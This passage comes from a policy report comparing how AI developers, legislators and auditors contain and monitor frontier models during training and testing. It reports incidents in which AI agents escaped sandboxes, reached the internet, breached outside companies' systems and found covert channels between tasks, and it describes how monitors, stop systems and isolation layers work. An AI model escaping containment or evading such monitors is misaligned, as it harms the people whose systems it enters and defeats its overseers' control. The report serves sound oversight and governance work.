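OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards if another developer has already released a comparably dangerous system, so that weakening them wouldn't add to the risk. It then promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports this. The commentary welcomes the clause, partly because it might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Williams and Freund made a similar argument for Anthropic's rewrite.

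A vague standard leaves room to respond to a model nobody foresaw. OpenAI's response to Astra went well beyond what the framework specified.

### Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for hacking. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company reached this view after a few days of test results and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking ability.

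OpenAI sensibly acted before the evidence was conclusive, as Anthropic had done when it activated ASL-3. But OpenAI's response was narrower than the halt described in its framework. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. By August 18, some training and testing met those requirements, while many other jobs were still waiting for an upgrade.

OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, or that the new requirements were the specification its framework asked for. But the company wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result, all within a few weeks, and outsiders had no earlier text to compare the standard with.

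On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. Since it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that too, and it discovered and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In another test, it escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, so a laboratory's own sandboxes need to be strong enough to withstand similar attacks.

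Astra had these abilities before OpenAI knew about them. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models with Critical capability, but that rule can take effect only after somebody measures the capability. At least part of the training that took Astra over the threshold therefore happened under weaker rules. With a safety margin, the stricter rules would have applied earlier.

OpenAI also assessed Astra's intent. It gave the model the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the July breach, and offered it chances to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra did not try in any of them.

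This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it looks. Zero attempts in 300 tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of 1 percent. At that rate, about 100 agents would make an attempt in an exercise that runs 10,000. The test also resembles an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely, so it is less useful for predicting how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

### Matching by model and by task

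OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, set out rules that depend on both the model and what it is doing. The table shows the main additions.

| Work | Below GPT-5.6 Sol's capability | At Sol's capability or above | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and tests with tools | No blanket rule | Monitoring | Monitoring; strictest isolation |
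| Other work with tools | No blanket rule | No blanket rule | Monitoring; strictest isolation |
| Work without tools | No blanket rule | No blanket rule | Strictest isolation |
| Hacking-related work | Strictest isolation | Strictest isolation, plus any monitoring above | Strictest isolation, plus any monitoring above |

Any job that runs code written by a model now also needs a stronger sandbox, whichever model wrote the code. In July, breaking into a single shared service had been enough to reach the internet. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that breaking into one job or service would no longer be enough.

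This is a practical example of matching containment to an adversary. Like the biosafety manual, it accounts for the task as well as the hazard.

Using both also protects against some mistakes in ranking the models. Ranking by size would have placed the research model behind most of the July attack too low, but the August rules would still have required the strictest isolation for it because it was doing a hacking test.

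The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a short piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

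The last part is the most valuable, because in June on-call staff saw agents misusing the shared service and let the test continue. Under the new rule, staff facing a serious alert must stop the test unless they have a reason to continue. But an agent could still have about an hour between detection and a pause, which is a long time for a fast model with an open connection.

### What the controls cost

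OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give a sum. Immediately after the July breach, it stopped its leading models from running code or using tools with possible internet access in its research clusters, then let jobs resume one by one. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28, when some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

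OpenAI says ongoing monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference computing it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce output. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes this as an addition to that computing. Monitoring adds less than 20 percent to the computing for the whole training run, because reinforcement learning also uses computing to update the model's weights.

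Suppose a run uses 10 million chip-hours, with 60 percent spent on the model's attempts at tasks and 40 percent on updating the weights. If every attempt uses tools, OpenAI has to monitor 6 million chip-hours. Monitoring adds 20 percent to that, which is 1.2 million chip-hours, or 12 percent of the run. If only half the attempts use tools, it adds 6 percent. A capability test involves almost no updating, so monitoring one would add close to 20 percent.

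With a fixed number of chips, a 12 percent addition would lengthen three months of continuous training by about 11 days. OpenAI's two pauses between July and October together lasted about 25 days. The comparison is rough, because the pauses didn't stop all research, and monitoring alone wouldn't have prevented them. Still, it suggests that containment failures can delay a laboratory more than fairly thorough monitoring does.

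### The second pause and offline training

OpenAI paused training a second time after a lapse on September 20, which happened despite the August upgrades (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company promised to resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

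During the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training, covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misaligned behavior. OpenAI doubts that these safety cases can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. That doubt is reasonable, but it makes it more important to say what evidence would be enough to continue a training run.

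In October OpenAI went further than its August network controls and said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Models therefore can't practice on the live web, which is a loss for tasks that involve searching. But the rule applies whether a frontier model is rated High, rated Critical or not yet tested, so late or incorrect measurement matters less.

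According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the isolation has three layers: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI had its strongest models attack this setup, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for OpenAI to find such weaknesses itself, but they also show that no one should rely heavily on a single layer.

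### Three stages and a stop button

OpenAI's policy, published on November 18, ties containment mainly to the stage a model has reached. Isolation is strictest during research, which can involve very large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 OpenAI set to work on a math problem.

At the next stage, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI recognizes this as a major increase in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and reruns records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. Employees who use it for coding must normally leave on an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions.

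A model therefore leaves its strongest isolation largely because it behaved well in tests. The 2025 objection about rare catastrophic actions also applies here. If the tests were wrong, monitoring is the main protection. By November, OpenAI monitored all inference by frontier models in research and internal deployment, so the August distinction between Astra and Sol no longer mattered much for monitoring.

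OpenAI has also changed how it stops a model. On September 20, monitors detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. If the August rule applied to that alert, staff should have paused the work roughly two hours earlier. Now, when a monitor detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and pages the security team. This removes the slowest step, which seems worth an occasional false alarm.

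OpenAI stops models through Control Room, which cuts off their ability to produce output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The delay exists because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking them continuously, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The delay matters because 10,000 agents could do about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds.

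OpenAI will investigate any failed safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that oversees the framework, settles disagreements. This gives employees a way to raise early warnings, which they apparently lacked in May and June.

### Commitments and descriptions

OpenAI has published two frameworks and a series of announcements, and they don't bind it equally.

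| Measure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at High before release, and at Critical during development | Preparedness Framework | Voluntary commitment, which OpenAI interprets itself |
| Risk assessment, security and incident response under specific laws | Frontier Governance Framework | Account of how OpenAI meets legal duties |
| Monitoring certain work with tools; pausing after a serious alert | August announcement | Internal requirement |
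| Alerts within 30 minutes | August announcement | Target |
| Safety documents before continuing frontier training | September guidelines | Proposal that OpenAI is still developing |
| Offline training; stops within 35 seconds | October and November announcements | Description of current practice |

OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit laws in California and the EU. The framework covers loss of control as well as misuse, and it applies legal thresholds based on computing power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds and includes practices that go beyond the law.

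The lower half of the table lists the measures that now do most to contain a model. OpenAI could presumably reconnect its training environment without breaking the Preparedness Framework, if it judged the other safeguards sufficient. In August it promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together, but it doesn't appear to have published a third version by early December. The offline rule and the duty to pause after an unresolved alert are good practices, and adding them to the framework would make them commitments.

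OpenAI's approach to outside review has also varied. In the original framework, OpenAI promised independent audits, a promise the 2025 commentary accuses it of ignoring. Version 2 called for outside review only when OpenAI thought a release warranted it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from a secure space on its premises. These assessments could give outsiders evidence that written policies can't provide about whether the monitors work.

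On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary, notes that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

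## Google DeepMind and other developers: what their frameworks commit them to

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, ties some safeguards to a model's ability to evade oversight. Anthropic's policy makes that ability one part of a threshold, and OpenAI studies it but has not set a threshold. The fourth edition of Google's framework, version 3.1, came out on April 17, 2026, and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

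### Critical levels and the security attached to them

Google built its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly around Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to do so. The framework defines five of these levels and recommends, for each one, the security level at which developers should protect the model's weights, using RAND's numbering.

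| Critical level | A model reaches it when it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe expected harm | 2+ |
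| AI research: acceleration | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

Google added Level 2+, which starts from RAND's Level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These are largely the attackers that RAND assigns to Level 3. The added measures include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and sandboxes for processing untrusted data.

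Google says it stops short of Level 3 for weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But they wouldn't have to steal it themselves, since a criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them. Google itself mentions leaks as a danger.

For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model. It expects automated defenses to limit the harm, so it considers stronger security not worth the burden on innovation. Google therefore sets security partly by the expected harm, as aviation does, and partly by how much the security would burden innovation.

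The levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google can accept less for its own models. It may decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google recommends Level 4 for automated research but, like Anthropic, says the whole field must adopt it.

### When the safeguards apply

Google requires a capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Later versions get a quicker check, and a full assessment only if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model crosses the level before the next assessment. OpenAI's framework has no such safety margin.

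For the two research levels, Google can also use evidence of its own progress, because it reasons that no outsider is likely to put more effort into automating AI research than it does. That is sensible, but a model reaches the acceleration level only after staff have used it and progress has sped up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating parts of the research.

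The framework has a larger gap for containment. Google must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing a model externally, but not before using it internally. For the research levels, it must also do this before "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The framework does not require any of these deployment safeguards for development to continue.

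Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, weeks after version 3.1 came out. Nothing in the framework clearly required anyone to keep the test machines offline. Google can also skip the capability assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the risk would be acceptable whatever level the model had reached. Releasing a model to only a few testers limits how many people could misuse it, but not what the model itself could do from a tester's machine.

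Google also doesn't use hacking ability to decide how strongly to contain a model. When a model reaches its cyber level, the response is to add safeguards on release and protect the weights better. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. By contrast, when a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use.

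### Models that could evade oversight

Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers weapons, and the other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers models that might reason their way around human control.

Situational awareness here means a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth means its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

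Google's trigger is a capability, so a model can reach it without ever having misbehaved. This is a good choice, because a model skilled at hiding its behavior may give little sign of its intent. The trigger is also met if Google can't rule out that the model could undermine control, even without proof that it could. Anthropic applied the same standard when it activated ASL-3.

Once a model reaches the level, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including the risk from high-risk internal uses. If it finds the remaining risk of internal deployment unacceptable, it must add safeguards. Google gives the example of monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It could also limit the model's tools and access, audit its work or give it more alignment training. Google must judge the risk acceptable before an external release or a high-risk internal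 deployment, but development can continue in the meantime.

A finding about a model's capabilities starts the process, but Google can reach that judgment and end the process without adding any safeguards if it finds the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. However, the abilities that bring a model to this level would also help it pass an alignment test. It would be safer to require monitoring for every model at this level and treat good test results as additional evidence.

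Passages quoted by METR show that version 3.0 of Google's framework gave misalignment its own critical levels. Version 3.1 moved misalignment to the lower tier, where Google doesn't require a safety case or recommend a particular security level. But Google had described the earlier approach as exploratory, and the new version sets out a process for deciding whether to accept the risk.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, calls this arguably the most important tracked level to get right. It criticizes the definition as vague and says Google doesn't specify which tests would show that a model has reached the level. It still calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, because the lower tier makes Google deal with risks before they become severe.

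### Who decides at Google

Google's framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to approve the assessment of remaining risk, along with a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. The GovAI commentary objects that Google doesn't say who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", although its Argon report covers independent external testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

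Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Critics feared that the team would lose access and independence. Google hasn't published who applies the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the move affects decisions made under it.

The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C- for existential safety in July 2026. Its reviewers judged several efforts "entirely inadequate", among them Google's commitments on monitoring and Meta's on loss of control. They also questioned the industry's reliance on reading models' reasoning because "detection is not prevention". A monitor can prevent harm if it blocks an action before it runs, so that claim is too sweeping. But Google's framework doesn't require its monitors to be able to block actions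 in this way.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, last updated in December 2025, covers nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for stopping work. None of the nine is about isolating a model during tests or monitoring it during internal deployment. Companies wrote these policies mainly to prevent theft and post-release misuse.

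| Developer | Dangers covered in December 2025 | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Weapons; hacking; automated AI research | Yes | None found |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | None found |

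The last column matters most for containment, because a laboratory whose policy can stop only a release may keep training and testing a model it considers too dangerous for the public. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 policies.

Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to decide on safeguards and deployment. For weapons, a model rates "high" if it gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, and "critical" if it makes a known threat significantly easier for someone with little skill. The autonomy category comes closest to a containment trigger, because it covers what a model could do by itself.

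Amazon's rule is that the team developing a model will apply "appropriate safeguards" if tests show that the model has crossed a critical threshold. This leaves the company to decide at that point whether the model needs a better sandbox, closer monitoring or only more filters for its users.

Meta has since replaced its policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control as well as the earlier policy's risks of hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, starting with one on its Muse Spark model.

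The older Meta policy set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This test makes much less sense for containment than for misuse, where it has some logic because an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. If Meta's model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital is harmed just as much even if a competitor's model could have done the same. Meta did promise in the old policy to stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk.

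xAI has revised its framework twice since METR's comparison. xAI (2025) wrote the December 31 version to comply with California law, and described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. That wording doesn't oblige xAI to use any of them. xAI (2026) follows the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in its June 30 version. It also plans to keep checking for new kinds of risk and to update its controls when it finds them.

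### Scoring the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded the same 12 companies in December 2025. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

The researchers also calculated that an imaginary company that matched the best policy on each criterion would score 54 percent overall.

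| Part of the policy | Best on every criterion | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks, including containment | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

SaferAI counts containment as part of treating risks, along with deployment safeguards and evidence that a model is safe. It defines containment mainly in terms of information security, so a good score would be only weak evidence that a company's test machines are offline.

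The researchers found protections against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of measures they would take. Many also promised to develop safeguards later, so outsiders could not judge in advance whether they would be adequate. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left companies free to decide even whether to pause development.

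SaferAI's ideal policy would set one threshold for how dangerous a model is and another that the safeguards must meet once the model reaches the first. For example, a developer could write that once a model can get around basic oversight, its monitors must catch 99 of 100 staged sabotage attempts before staff use the model. Google's rule on stealth sets a threshold for danger but none for safeguards, relying instead on Google's judgment that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

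All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used terms like "severe" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The Hugging Face breach later showed why that search matters, because its motive was unexpected.

Independent checks were also rare. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers point out that other high-risk industries use such roles to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Companies could gain most by copying one another in governance, perhaps because other industries already have models to follow.

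The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, whereas aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The 54 percent figure is a fairer target because at least one AI company had already adopted each practice included in it, though adopting all of them at once would be harder than adopting any one.

The study graded written frameworks, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its framework. OpenAI's move to offline training would receive no credit under these criteria unless the company wrote it into its framework. A company could also score well by promising measures it never carries out. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgment.

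The ranking is also out of date. Anthropic ranked first before it dropped most of its fixed levels, and Google, Meta and xAI have since published new versions of their frameworks. The criticism of vague standards still applies to Google's version 3.1, where "acceptable" remains the test for most decisions.

### The developers compared

The table combines each developer's framework with the more important rules it has published elsewhere. The Microsoft and Amazon rows describe the policies that METR compared in December 2025. All seven developers decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough, and none of their frameworks gives an outside body the power to stop a test.

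| Developer | Trigger | Assumed adversary | Containment required | Evidence required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds; a significant rise in risk from an internal model | Misusers; thieves, excluding states and sophisticated insiders; a misaligned model | Existing ASL-3 protections; no automatic increase in isolation | Regular risk reports | Its leaders; outsiders in limited cases |
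| OpenAI | High and Critical capability; also the stage and task | Misusers; thieves; a model able to defeat its sandbox | Safeguards during development at Critical; in practice, offline training and monitoring | Capability tests and an argument that safeguards are sufficient | Internal advisory group, leaders and a board committee; outside assessors by agreement |
| Google | Five critical levels and two tracked levels | Misusers; non-state thieves and insiders; a model able to evade basic oversight | Recommended security for weights; monitoring of high-risk internal use if Google finds the risk unacceptable without it | Risk assessment; a safety case at critical levels | An unnamed internal body; outside experts "as needed" |
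| Meta | Risk thresholds in three areas | Misusers; a model outside human control | Measures that depend on the assessed risk | Tests; Safety & Preparedness Reports | Mainly the company |
| Microsoft | Rating from low to critical | Misusers; thieves; a highly autonomous model | Security for weights; a halt under some conditions | In-depth capability assessment | Mainly the company |
| Amazon | Critical capability thresholds | Misusers; thieves; a model that automates AI research | "Appropriate safeguards" | Capability tests | Mainly the company |
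| xAI | Numerical thresholds it "may" use | Malicious users; a model outside human control | Controls that it updates as new risks appear | Mainly benchmark scores | The company, with some third-party review |

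## Laws, official guidance and outside auditors

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the developers' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. A covered company must write down how it manages the most serious risks, follow what it wrote, and report certain incidents. None of these laws specifies how isolated a given model must be, so developers still make most decisions about containment. Official guidance and outside auditors can partly make up for this, but the guidance is optional and auditors see only what their agreements allow.

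### Three laws built on the developer's own framework

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

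California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
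|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce four kinds of risk, including loss of control | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | Much the same as California's |
| Evidence | Model evaluations and a written case that the risk is acceptable; outside evaluators by default | The developer's own assessments; no compulsory audit | Mainly the developer's own assessments |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
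| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Left to the developer | How much risk to accept; which attackers to withstand | Thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors | Much the same as California's |

The AI Act allows much larger fines than California's law. A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company has the heavier duties.

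The EU Code comes closest to a containment rule. It treats a model as a possible insider that might copy itself out or commit sabotage, and its measures against insiders include sandboxes such as virtual machines. Signatories must name the kinds of attackers their security should stop, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't do. They must also allow a safety margin when they judge a risk acceptable. But they can substitute other measures that achieve the same goal. The Code also lists sandboxes among measures for protecting unreleased weights, so a developer could arguably comply with a sandbox that keeps the weights in but leaves strangers on the internet exposed to the model.

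The EU's rules are weak on internal deployment. The AI Act applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that a laboratory keeps for itself. The Code calls for assessment throughout a model's life, including lighter evaluations at set points during development, which helps with models that the company will eventually sell.

California deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, supports this kind of coverage in *The Conversation We Need to Have About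 Regulating AI* (2026), arguing that advanced models can be put to risky uses internally as well as after release. But the public can't read the summaries, and the law doesn't define adequate containment.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July breach of Hugging Face fell far short of that. Most of the incidents that developers must report to California involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to defeat controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to produce such behavior and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July agents met that description. The EU Code is stricter and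 requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days.

The bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was stronger. It would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed that ban, which would have let a regulator challenge a developer's judgment as well as its paperwork. Because the ban concerned deployment, it wouldn't have settled how to contain a model during testing.

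California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes it risky to publish a policy that staff ignore. The threat of a penalty also encourages vagueness, because committing to weekly sandbox tests creates a legal risk that promising "appropriate" isolation avoids. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" certain thresholds, which leaves little for a prosecutor to enforce, and OpenAI keeps its rule on offline training outside its Preparedness Framework. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to answer the same specific questions about isolation and monitoring in its framework.

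Lawsuits may reach conduct that these laws miss. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face breach and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Liability has the advantage of not depending on what a developer promised in its framework, but it works only after someone has been harmed and has noticed. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions.

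### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

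The two-page text is more specific about containment than the American state laws. Signatories agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and to make sure models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. An external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

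The companies set dates for these steps at a December 3 meeting with the administration. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

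An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on time, give it a narrow assignment and truthfully report that it had met the hiring deadline.

The accord is still useful because it gives six competitors the same short list of tasks and makes it awkward for any of them to go without an auditor. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it to reporters as a start. According to its text, some of its measures may eventually belong in law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so the January standards may matter more than their voluntary status suggests.

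### Australia's guidance on test environments

The 2026 breaches happened in test environments, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance specifically on such environments on November 12. ASD wrote it for organizations that test AI models or agents for hacking ability or are preparing to use them in cyber defense. These include government bodies, businesses of any size and AI laboratories. The guidance mainly addresses the senior leaders who authorize the tests, such as chief information security officers. It doesn't cover agents in ordinary use.

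Testers should begin with threat modeling, working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. ASD also wants them to rehearse an emergency shutdown and confirm that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. Without a rehearsal, there is little assurance that the shutdown will work. OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in September shows why the rehearsal should include the people who decide to order a shutdown. After an incident or evaluation, the organization should fix the weaknesses it found and use the lessons in later tests.

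ASD focuses on higher-risk testing, which it identifies by the test's setting rather than by a capability score. A test falls into this group if the model can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or if testers have reduced its safeguards. Testers can therefore choose containment before anyone has measured the model. Capability is considered during threat modeling, because a more skilled agent can misuse the same permission in more ways. But the result depends on how well testers anticipate what the agent might do, and OpenAI's engineers did not foresee hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries.

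Britain's AISI made similar changes after its own incident, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered both the design of the tests and the environments they ran in. Changing the task can reduce the need for containment. For example, an exercise that can't be completed without deceiving people needs a much stronger barrier than a self-contained puzzle.

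### Four levels of assurance for an audit

An auditor's approval means little unless readers know how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. The levels grade the audit, not the model or its containment, so auditors could complete a very thorough audit of a laboratory and report that its sandbox is weak.

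AAL-1 matches current best practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not feasible yet. At AAL-3, auditors would take still fewer assumptions for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

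Evidence at the higher levels could come from the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Computing records are particularly useful for containment because they might show agents running where nobody had authorized them. To protect secrets, some members of the audit team could inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

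How long an audit's conclusion stays true matters more than how long the audit takes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that a test cluster is offline should expire when an engineer connects a new service to it. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, along with a new review after a major release or serious incident and automated checks of settings that change often.

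The proposal also addresses a conflict of interest found in the Common Criteria, where vendors pay their evaluators. It calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain influence if the industry accepts the idea. Their interest supports the case for auditing the auditors, though it isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal.

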